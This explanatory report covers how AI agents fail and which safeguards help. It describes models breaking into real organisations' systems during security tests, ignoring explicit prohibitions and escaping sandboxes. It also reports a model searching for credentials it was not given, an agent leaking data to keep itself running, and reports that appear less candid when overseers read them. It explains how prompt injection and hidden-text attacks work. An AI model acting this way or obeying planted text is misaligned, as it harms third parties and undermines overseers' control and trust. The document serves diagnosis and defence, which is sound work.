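# Which safeguards protect an AI agent against error, manipulation, data exposure and misaligned goals

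## What an AI agent is and the four ways trust in it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as mail, files or a command line, and reading what they return. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text that a person can use or ignore, an agent sends the message, edits the file or runs the command itself. It often has the access rights of the person it works for, so a fault in the model's output can take effect before anyone has looked at it. Firms that deploy agents protect them with extra training, filters on incoming text, approval prompts, narrow permissions, isolated environments and logs. A safeguard that stops an outsider from tricking the agent may not prevent an ordinary mistake, and it can be hard to tell from a leaked document which of the two caused the leak. Choosing or assessing safeguards therefore starts with understanding how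 an agent works and the separate things its user relies on it for.

### The agent's loop

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrid systems in which ordinary software surrounds one or more models and gives them memory and tools. Some tools only fetch information, for instance by searching files, while others change something outside the agent by writing a file, sending an email or running a command.

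*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the software and the model take turns in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt, the text given to the model, from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces, often after some intermediate reasoning, either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is an action for the software to carry out. After each tool call, the software appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again, until the model produces a final message. A single task can take hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the old one, so whatever the agent read at an early step still affects later ones, at least until the software condenses a long session into a summary.

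An assistant that answers a firm's mail might have three tools: one to read incoming messages, one to look up customer files and one to send replies. A customer writes to ask when a contract expires. The software places the message in the prompt, and the model requests a search of the customer files. The file comes back as text, and the model finds the date in it and requests that a reply be sent to a given address. The software sends the reply, and the model reports to the staff that the enquiry is closed. When the reply is sent, the prompt contains the firm's instructions, a message from someone outside the firm and the contents of a confidential file in one continuous text.

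Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put a single step of this loop into a formula:

*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Trₜ₋₁*, *Mₜ* )

The model *f* draws its next action *aₜ* from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Trₜ₋₁* of earlier actions and their results, and the memory *Mₜ* that persists between sessions. Because the model samples its action, the same situation can lead to different actions. The formula has no term for who had the authority to give instructions. An outsider's message becomes part of the trajectory and affects the next action through the same computation as the firm's instructions.

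### Why instructions and data share one text

Developers label the parts of a prompt to rank them, but the labels don't isolate any part from the rest. Bolin explains that each item in a Codex prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by writing queries that fix in advance which part is command and which part is data, and the database engine keeps the two apart. A language model does not separate them. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from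 all the text so far, so a sentence in a document can shift that prediction just as a sentence from the user can. If a recruiter's software uses a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve it, the model may treat that line as part of its task.

Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in material given to an agent so that the agent serves the attacker. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers eliminated SQL injection. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can manipulate into using its privileges. In his view, a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

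The loop makes an agent riskier than a chatbot. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, point out that each pass through it can introduce flawed reasoning, drift from what the user meant, or hijacking by something the agent has just read. Kim and colleagues find a general trade-off between flexibility and security along seven dimensions of design, including how far an agent can trust its inputs, how sensitive its data are, and whether it can change things as well as look them up. The mail assistant is high-risk on all three because anyone can write to it, it reads customer files, and it sends mail that nobody can recall.

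### Four histories of one leaked file

Suppose a customer's file has ended up with an outsider. This could have happened in at least four ways, which correspond to four properties the firm was relying on.

The assistant may have picked the wrong address, say because two customers share a surname. In that case it lacked competence. A competent agent does what its user asked correctly and judges the effects of its actions rightly. Díaz and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a request to "email Mike about the project update" leads an agent to send sensitive information to the wrong Mike. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to report each month on his personal bank accounts. Mac gave it read-only access and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called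 "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, his savings and his largest expenses to a channel named "Exec-team" in his company's Slack. No attacker was involved. The agent could reach the channel because Mac had connected his work account to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections.

In another version of events, an incoming mail told the assistant to forward the file, and it complied. The assistant lacked injection resistance, which means not letting text from unauthorised sources direct its actions. An injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content the agent reads, as here, and direct when they arrive in the user's own prompt, for example when the user pastes in text supplied by an attacker. A person reading the mail may see nothing odd, because attackers can hide their text in white letters on a white background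 or in characters that do not print (Microsoft, 2025).

The word "unauthorised" matters in this definition because the firm wants the assistant to act on many of the requests in customer mail. A customer may ask for a copy of their own contract, but has no authority to ask for somebody else's or to tell the assistant to set the firm's rules aside. The property therefore concerns what each source is entitled to ask for, which a filter that only looks for imperative sentences will miss.

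The file may also have gone out because the assistant was serving a target that nobody had authorised. Suppose it came to treat a low number of open enquiries as its goal, and attached complete files to its replies so that nobody would need to write again. It knew the address, and no outsider steered it. This is a failure of goal alignment, which holds when the agent pursues the aim its user authorised, within the limits the user would accept. An overeager action breaks those limits: it serves the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one from the company's incident log, in which a programming agent met an authentication error and, without asking, began to search configuration files for other credentials it might use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* includes examples of models that, to finish a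 task, escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. A departure from the authorised aim itself would look more like the case in Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026), which covers an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry with an autonomous agent called Cass. If Cass gave out the information to keep itself running, it was pursuing an aim that no user had authorised.

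Finally, the assistant may have done as asked, answering the right person on the right subject, with no hostile text in its inbox. But its memory held notes from an earlier session with another client, and it included some of them in the reply. This breaches confidentiality, which requires that information reach only the people, systems and sessions entitled to it. Mudgal and colleagues traced such leaks in their MemLeak experiments, which *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises. Their test system kept several simulated users' memories in one pool, and a search on behalf of one user could return another's entries. The fault lay in the store and the search, so separating the users' entries, or checking who owned an entry before passing it on, blocked the leak without any change to the model.

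### Three causes and an outcome

Competence, injection resistance and goal alignment concern why the agent took an action, while confidentiality concerns an outcome, where the information ended up. A failure of any of the first three can expose information, and so can a badly built memory store even when none of them has failed.

The crossed session can overlap with incompetence, but it is a separate failure. If the store returns each entry with its owner's name attached, a careful enough agent could notice that the notes belong to someone else, and one that copies them into another client's mail has made an error as well. If the entry arrives as bare text, the agent cannot tell whose it is, and a more capable model would not help. The firm has to repair the store in either case.

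This asymmetry affects what a safeguard can cover. A measure aimed at one cause of disclosure leaves the other causes in place. For example, training the mail assistant to ignore planted instructions doesn't stop it from confusing two customers with the same surname. A measure aimed at the outcome can work whatever the cause. Anthropic makes this point about credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. If they never enter the sandbox, they can't be taken out of it, whether by a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected workaround or an attacker. But such a measure protects only against that outcome. An assistant that can't send files to strangers can still promise a customer a refund the firm never offered, or delete a month of correspondence following instructions in an email.

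It also affects how much one can infer from a clean record. A year without leaks is some evidence of confidentiality, but only weak evidence of injection resistance, because perhaps nobody attacked the agent, and of goal alignment, because perhaps the agent never faced a task where a forbidden shortcut would have helped.

### Earlier ways of dividing trust

The idea that trust has separable parts is much older than AI agents. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in a study of trust within organisations, treated trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and traced it to three perceived qualities of that party. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. They argued that each quality can vary independently of the others. In an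 example that resembles the misdirected mail, a well-meaning mentor who lacks ability may not know who in the company ought to learn what, and so may damage the career of the person they want to help. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students who use a general-purpose agent, applies the model to software. According to the paper, an agent can produce good output while failing to respect the limits of its authorisation, and a user must ask both whether the agent should have acted at all and whether it acted correctly.

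*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups the ways an AI system might cause harm by which countermeasures work against them. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In mistakes, it causes harm without realising it. The paper adds structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault, and warns that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Anthropic lists four reasons a programming agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

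| | Competence | Injection resistance | Goal alignment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues, on people | Ability | No counterpart | Benevolence and integrity | Discreetness, as part of integrity |
| Shah and colleagues, on highly capable AI | Mistakes | No clear place | Misalignment | No counterpart |
| Anthropic, on a programming agent | Honest mistakes | Prompt injection | Overeager behaviour; a misaligned model | No counterpart |

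The table has a gap at injection resistance for Mayer and colleagues because their model of trust between people had little need for it. A competent clerk does not mistake a sentence in a customer's letter for an order from the manager. They also treat discretion as a matter of character, which makes sense for a clerk, but an agent's discretion depends partly on storage and search software outside the language model, so it needs its own column. Text planted in an email by an outsider fits neither misuse nor mistakes in Shah and colleagues' scheme, because misuse requires the user to be the adversary and mistakes involve no adversary. Their misuse category has no column here because the four properties describe what a user can rely on, whereas when an employee steals files with the assistant's help, the user is the threat to the firm.

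Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from their paper because, in their view, testing and other ordinary safety engineering already make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. By "severe" they mean harm to humanity at large. Sending a customer file to the wrong address is far less harmful than that but can still seriously damage a firm, so their order of priorities does not apply to an office.

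Sources also use different terms for these failures. Google's *Focus on Agents* classes the mail sent to the wrong Mike as an accidental "rogue action", a risk "sometimes known as misalignment". Here it counts as a failure of competence. A buyer who reads that a product guards against misalignment should find out whether the seller means unauthorised aims or slips like this one, since the remedies differ. The framework of Siu and colleagues uses yet another division, with four security properties: authorised objectives, actions that serve them, authenticated sources of commands, and isolation of data.

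### What a safeguard can do, and how firmly

Some safeguards make a failure less likely, and others limit the damage it does. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the same two parts, and reports that better training and checks have steadily made failure less likely, while the possible damage has grown as people have given agents more access. If the mail assistant checks the address again before sending, an error is less likely. A rule that it can open only one customer's file per enquiry does not make an error less likely, but it prevents one error from exposing the whole register.

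Safeguards also differ in how reliable they are. Training, system prompts and model-based filters change what an agent or filter tends to do, so they sometimes fail. A limit enforced by ordinary software holds regardless of what the model produces. Microsoft calls the first kind probabilistic and the second deterministic. Díaz and colleagues describe a deterministic safeguard, a "policy engine" outside the model that checks each action before it happens. It might refuse any purchase above $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Mayer and colleagues had earlier observed something similar in people, who can cooperate without trust when external controls leave them with little to lose.

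However, the guarantee covers only what the rule restricts. If the firm's software lets the assistant reply only to the address from which a mail came, the slip between two surnames can no longer happen. But an attacker who writes in and asks for another customer's file will still receive it, because the reply goes to the sender. Restricting the assistant to the sender's own file prevents this attack too, but it also turns away a customer's accountant or spouse with a good reason to ask. Neither rule blocks notes from another client that remain in the assistant's memory. Díaz and colleagues concede that simple static rules have a general difficulty, because sending a mail after reading a document can be either the assigned task or data theft, and such a rule can hardly distinguish the two. They therefore combine enforced limits with checks by models, which can take context into account but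 can't give a guarantee.

Microsoft sorts its defences into prevention, detection and mitigation of impact, and notes that each may be probabilistic or deterministic. In 2025 it still considered deterministic detection of indirect injection an open research problem, so its firm guarantees come mostly from mitigating impact, through access controls and blocks on known ways of moving data out. Microsoft uses "detection" to mean catching hostile text before the model acts on it, which makes a failure less likely.

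Logs and audits provide detection in the everyday sense of finding out afterwards. They cannot undo a failure such as the disclosure of a file, but they let a firm inform the customer, correct the fault and learn which safeguard was missing. How much they reveal depends on what they record. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A reply sent to the wrong customer by mistake and a reply dictated by an attacker could leave the same entry in the mail assistant's log, recording the send tool, the firm's own account and one attached file.

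## How to tell which property failed in an incident

To find out why the mail assistant sent the file, an investigator needs more than a record of the sending. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how much can be learned from an action alone. One of them reviewed all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that measure whether agents obey planted instructions, and for each task thought of a situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same thing. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address is theft if a web page asked for it, but ordinary help if the user has hired an agency to apply for a visa. Making an outsider the owner of a software project could be a takeover, or it could be part of bringing in a new technical lead.

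The exercise depends on one person's sense of what is plausible, and plausible situations may still be rare. A transfer of $30,000 in instalments of just under $10,000 is worth checking whoever requested it, even if a bank's daily limit could explain it. The content of an action is therefore some evidence about what went wrong, but it isn't conclusive, because it doesn't show who requested the action, for what purpose, or who was entitled to the data.

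### Four questions about authority

Siu and colleagues propose checking four properties at every step of an agent's work. Source authorisation holds if whoever issued the command had the authority to issue it. Task alignment holds if somebody with authority approved the agent's overall objective. Action alignment holds if the individual action serves the agent's current objective. Data isolation holds if information stays within the boundaries between users, sessions, tasks and privilege levels.

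Two examples show how action alignment differs from task alignment. A shopping agent is allowed to order groceries within a weekly budget. It chooses the groceries, then also orders an expensive blender that the budget doesn't cover. This is a failure of action alignment, because the agent kept its assigned objective but took one action outside it. If it had given up on groceries and begun shopping at large, ordering the same blender would have been a failure of task alignment. In the second example, a programming agent assigned to fix a storage overflow deletes the production database, which holds the live data of the company's service. If the agent was still trying to free up space, action alignment failed. If it had adopted destroying data as its objective, the same command would be a failure of task alignment.

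One failure can also cause others. Siu and colleagues describe a help desk agent investigating why a user called Bob cannot log in. It finds a planted claim in the support logs that Bob is an administrator and treats it as true (source authorisation). It then plans to give Bob more access (task alignment), does so (action alignment), and stores the false claim in memory, where a later session relies on it (data isolation). The investigator has to work back to the earliest failure, because someone who looked only at the last session would find a memory problem and miss the planted claim that caused it.

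Source authorisation corresponds closely to injection resistance, task alignment to goal alignment, and data isolation to confidentiality. The framework has no equivalent for competence because it identifies which boundary an agent crossed, not why. The programming agent may have deleted the database because it misread a directory name, or because it knew what the directory held but prioritised free space. Action alignment fails in both cases, but clearer directory names would help only in the first.

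### Changing one thing and running the agent again

Rerunning a failed session can help explain why the agent took the harmful step. The investigator cuts off the session record just before that step, changes one item in the prompt, the earlier steps or the memory, since the next action depends on all three, and lets the model continue from there. The tools are simulated so that no real mail goes out.

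Because the model samples its actions, one rerun is weak evidence. The investigator first runs the unedited record many times to learn how often the failure recurs. If it recurs at a rate *q* and an edit makes no difference, the chance of *n* clean runs (runs without the failure) in a row after the edit is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. If the failure occurs in half of all runs, five clean runs would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. If it occurs in one run in twenty, ten clean runs would happen by luck 60% of the time, and it takes 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

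For the mail assistant, the investigator would try three edits, each time starting from the original record and changing only one thing. To test for injection, they would replace the outsider's message with one that makes the same enquiry without instructing the assistant. To test for a lack of competence, they would add the missing customer number and address for each of the two people who share a surname. To test goal alignment, they would add a plain statement that complete files must not leave the firm, or that sending this one would harm the customer.

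| Edit to the record | If the wrong mail stops | If the wrong mail continues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the outsider's instruction | Injection resistance failed | The instruction was not the cause, or not the only one |
| Add the fact that tells the customers apart | Competence failed, if the assistant could have found the fact; otherwise the firm had not supplied it | The assistant did not go wrong for want of this fact |
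| State the limit or the harm plainly | The assistant respects the limit when it is plain, but had missed it or never received it | Goal alignment probably failed |

The edit that tests goal alignment has to be interpreted differently from the others. If the assistant stops once it sees the limit, that is fairly reassuring about its goals. If it continues, that is worrying, provided the investigator has already ruled out a planted instruction as a possible cause.

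Sometimes either of two changes would have stopped the email. For example, an outsider may have asked for a file, and the assistant may have sent it only because it mistook the outsider for a customer with the same name. Both the request and the mistake were necessary, so a safeguard against either would have prevented this incident.

Whatever the result of the reruns, the investigator should also check every time whether data crossed a boundary. They can do this without explaining the assistant's behaviour. They list each piece of information in the reply, note whose it is and where it came from, and check whether the recipient was entitled to it. This check would catch the notes from another client's session, even if the assistant did everything else right. None of the three edits would remove those notes, because they are in the assistant's memory.

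### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

In 2026, Anthropic applied this kind of rerun to incidents that it had first explained without one. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

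Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It reasoned that the prompt had misinformed the models, that they had arguably been reasonable in taking real systems for simulated ones, and that they had pursued only the task they were given. The most recent of the three models had also stopped when it recognised a target as real. Anthropic added that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. It also thought that one model, Mythos 5, had gone further than it ideally should have, regardless of whether it believed the systems were real. In terms of the reruns above, Anthropic diagnosed a missing fact, based largely on what the models had written in their reasoning.

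By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed two alignment issues in addition to the operational failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, gave the full reassessment and also covered a fourth incident. The company now found biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

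Researchers investigating the Mythos 5 incident first tested whether the model could recognize real evidence. They showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident separately, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize real evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from doing so.

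The researchers next reran the session from two points with stronger signs that the environment was real, such as genuine certificate details. At the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, these signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. The edit for competence failed here because the model recognised the new evidence without changing its behaviour. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from taking its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

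Opus 4.7, an older model, made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had almost the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. In reruns of the unedited record, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate at about 67%, as expected if the model already believed the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data, without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

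Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 received different cues, one set about permission and the other about reality, so their results don't show that only Opus 4.7 respects limits. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when researchers reminded it in a user message that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It did need a stronger cue than Opus 4.7, which a notice in the environment deterred from most of its attacks. Mythos 5 continued unless it received a flat statement or a direct order.

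The order's effect also faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 55% of runs when one turn of its own work separated the order from the harmful step, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth. Anyone who compares edits should therefore insert them all at the same distance from the harmful step. Otherwise, an edit's position may account for more of the difference than its content.

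Reruns also undercut the most hopeful finding in the July report, that an internal research model had stopped on its own. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns that began at the same point and ran for up to ten further actions, and the company could not say whether it would have stopped later. The most helpful change was to the instructions. When researchers let the model end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its task with a command that a misconfiguration had disabled. The July report's diagnosis of an operational failure fits that incident better than the others, although this model, too, almost never considered that it might be attacking an outsider.

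### The same model in another laboratory

Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, so a misconfigured network could not explain what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In August the institute was more cautious about what the model believed than Anthropic had been in July. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

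The institute's own reruns appeared in November in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a session grows too long, an agent's software writes a summary of it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model attacked the maintainer of a real software project, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model resume its work with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

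After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. They point out that such a prohibition would normally come from the system or the user, and that an agent may reasonably give less weight to a line in its own notes. Even so, the result goes further than Anthropic's, because the model could state the harm correctly and its answer did not predict what it would do.

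Asking the agent can't replace the reruns, because its answers may not match its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Opus 4.7's answers had also depended on the wording. It said it was authorised in 75% of answers, but when the next question was who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that it was not authorised.

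The study also suggests a way to tell bias from ordinary error, which is to check whether the mistakes all favor the same conclusion, since ordinary errors should sometimes favor the opposite one. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers also keep. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern need not come from a wish to finish the task, however. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Further reruns could separate the two explanations by checking whether the pattern disappears when nothing in the task depends on whether the maintainer is simulated.

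### What reruns and replications leave uncertain

A rerun starts partway through the incident, so the record already contains the agent's earlier missteps, and the model may continue them partly because they are there. The simulated tools may also respond differently from the real ones. In Anthropic's studies, other language models classified most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited versions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects all versions alike.

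Anthropic tested how often such behaviour arises from a fresh start, using simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary workplace, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model also described the systems or the people in them as fake, which they were. The ranking doesn't consistently match real incidents either, since Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company but scored only 22%. But the behaviour also occurs outside security exercises. When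 Anthropic gave models programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing the edge of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the result, either by doing things it would otherwise avoid because it concludes that nothing is real, or by behaving better than usual because it concludes that someone is examining its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues think the second effect may partly explain why the newer Opus 5.5 did well in their study. They left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of these reruns because it recognised the simulation too often. The problem seems to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal measurements connected awareness of being tested to an actual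 choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic published little about which way those choices went.

Reruns of the mail assistant should use copies of real messages and realistic tool responses, because an obviously invented mailbox might change how the assistant acts. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has noted that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also say this in real use.

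### Overeager actions, between error and misalignment

The programming agent that met an authentication error and looked for other credentials was still working on its user's task, as an agent making an honest mistake would be. But it also exceeded what the user had allowed, as a misaligned agent might. Classing this step as a failure of goal alignment doesn't fully explain it, because the agent may not have known the limits. Siu and colleagues face the same difficulty. They class such an action under action alignment if the agent's objective is intact and under task alignment if the objective has shifted, but an observer can only infer which is true from the agent's conduct.

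In the 2026 incidents, Opus 4.7 could have asked whose system it was dealing with, but its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Mythos 5 did consider whether its environment was real, at one point writing that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then argued the concern away. An agent that had no means of learning the limit would be less at fault than either. Anthropic classes Opus 4.7's behaviour as reckless, and so as misaligned, even though a notice was enough to prevent most of it. The behaviour could also be called poor judgement about the effects of an action, which is a failure of competence. The finding that the model responded to information about permission matters more than which label is used.

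To find out why the mail assistant attached complete customer files to its replies, the investigator can add a rule that it may send only the page a customer asked about. If the attachments stop, the firm had probably never made the limit clear. The investigator should then repeat the test with the rule at the start of a long session, because the reminder to Mythos 5 quickly lost its effect. If the assistant goes back to attaching complete files after a dozen messages, it needs a restriction outside the model, even if it follows the rule at first.

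### Scheming or malfunction

A firm may also suspect that its agent hid what it was doing. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, where "covert" means that the system conceals its activities, aims or abilities from human oversight. They call behaviour "scheming-related" if it is not scheming but resembles it or might lead to it, such as misalignment without concealment. In more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X, they identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, which suggests that growing interest in the subject does not explain the whole increase.

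Not all of the 698 incidents are scheming, because an agent that openly ignores an instruction can also qualify. Many of the transcripts are screenshots selected by users, and these may leave out the part of the session that would explain the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also describe different weaknesses in laboratory evidence. A model may be playing a role that the experiment suggested, and a test that shows a model can deceive doesn't show that it tends to.

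Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, so on this definition they are scheming-related at most. Two results leave some doubt about how candid Mythos 5 was. When investigators presented a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences picked up signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 steps where the written reasoning mentioned a simulation. Anthropic regards such readings as inconclusive because the tool can invent things. They could mean that the model misled its readers or only that it was less certain than it sounded.

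An ordinary malfunction can look like concealment too. If the mail assistant reports an enquiry as closed and leaves out the attachment it sent, it may be hiding the attachment or just writing poor summaries. The investigator can rerun the task and change only one sentence in the instructions, so that half the runs say staff check every report and the other half say the reports go into an archive nobody reads. If the assistant leaves out the attachment about equally often in both, carelessness is the more likely explanation. If it mentions the attachment when told nobody will read the report but leaves it out when told staff will check, the firm has reason to worry that it is hiding the attachment.

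### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A firm that wrongly concludes that an outsider tricked its mail assistant will probably buy a filter for incoming messages. If the assistant had actually confused two customers with the same surname, the filter won't flag either customer's mail, and the next file will go to the wrong person for the same reason. Until then, the firm may take the absence of alarms as proof that the filter works.

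Anthropic's July diagnosis pointed towards tighter test environments and clearer prompts. The company thought its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. It still believes that isolation would have prevented its own incidents. But closing an accidental connection would not have helped at AISI, where the connection was intentional, and the three attacks in 25 reruns under an explicit prohibition show that clear instructions do not always prevent attacks either. The September diagnosis added work on training. It also exposed a weakness in a seemingly unrelated safeguard, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation also persuaded one of Anthropic's automated reviewers.

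The opposite mistake is to blame an incident entirely on the model's aims and wait for a better-behaved model. AISI (2026) investigated alignment while maintaining that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Similarly, if a firm's reruns don't show whether the mail assistant was careless or overeager, the firm can stop it from attaching complete files today and continue the reruns to decide what else is needed.

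## Safeguards against error

If reruns show that the mail assistant confused two customers, the firm needs to know how often it makes such mistakes to tell whether a safeguard has helped. Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, the share of attempts that end in a correct result, but this figure can make an agent that someone relies on all day seem more dependable than it is. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are independent of one another, it gets eight tasks in a row right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each step of a long task right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

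### Average success and success every time

Researchers measure repeated success with pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits the measure to Yao and colleagues. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which rises as attempts are added while pass^k falls. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, ran each task eight times and estimated the measure as

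pass^k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ C(*cᵢ*, *k*) / C(8, *k*)

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *cᵢ* is the number of runs in which the agent passed task *i*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For *k* = 8, a task counts only if the agent passed it in all eight runs. A Gemini model passed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once but none of them all eight times. A Claude Opus model passed 17 at least once and six of those all eight times.

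Failures in practice are far from independent, as eight-run results from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, show.

| Model | Average success in one run | Success in all eight runs | All eight, if failures were independent and tasks equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
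| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | Under 0.1% |

Most models do much better than independence would predict because they nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others. A firm can find out which tasks a model nearly always passes and give the rest to people. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini is dependable on about a fifth of the tasks and Kimi on none.

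*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger test of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, each run 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time.

The figure for 100 steps assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, which raises its chance of success, or the mistake may stay in the prompt and mislead the agent later.

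### Whether reliability has kept pace

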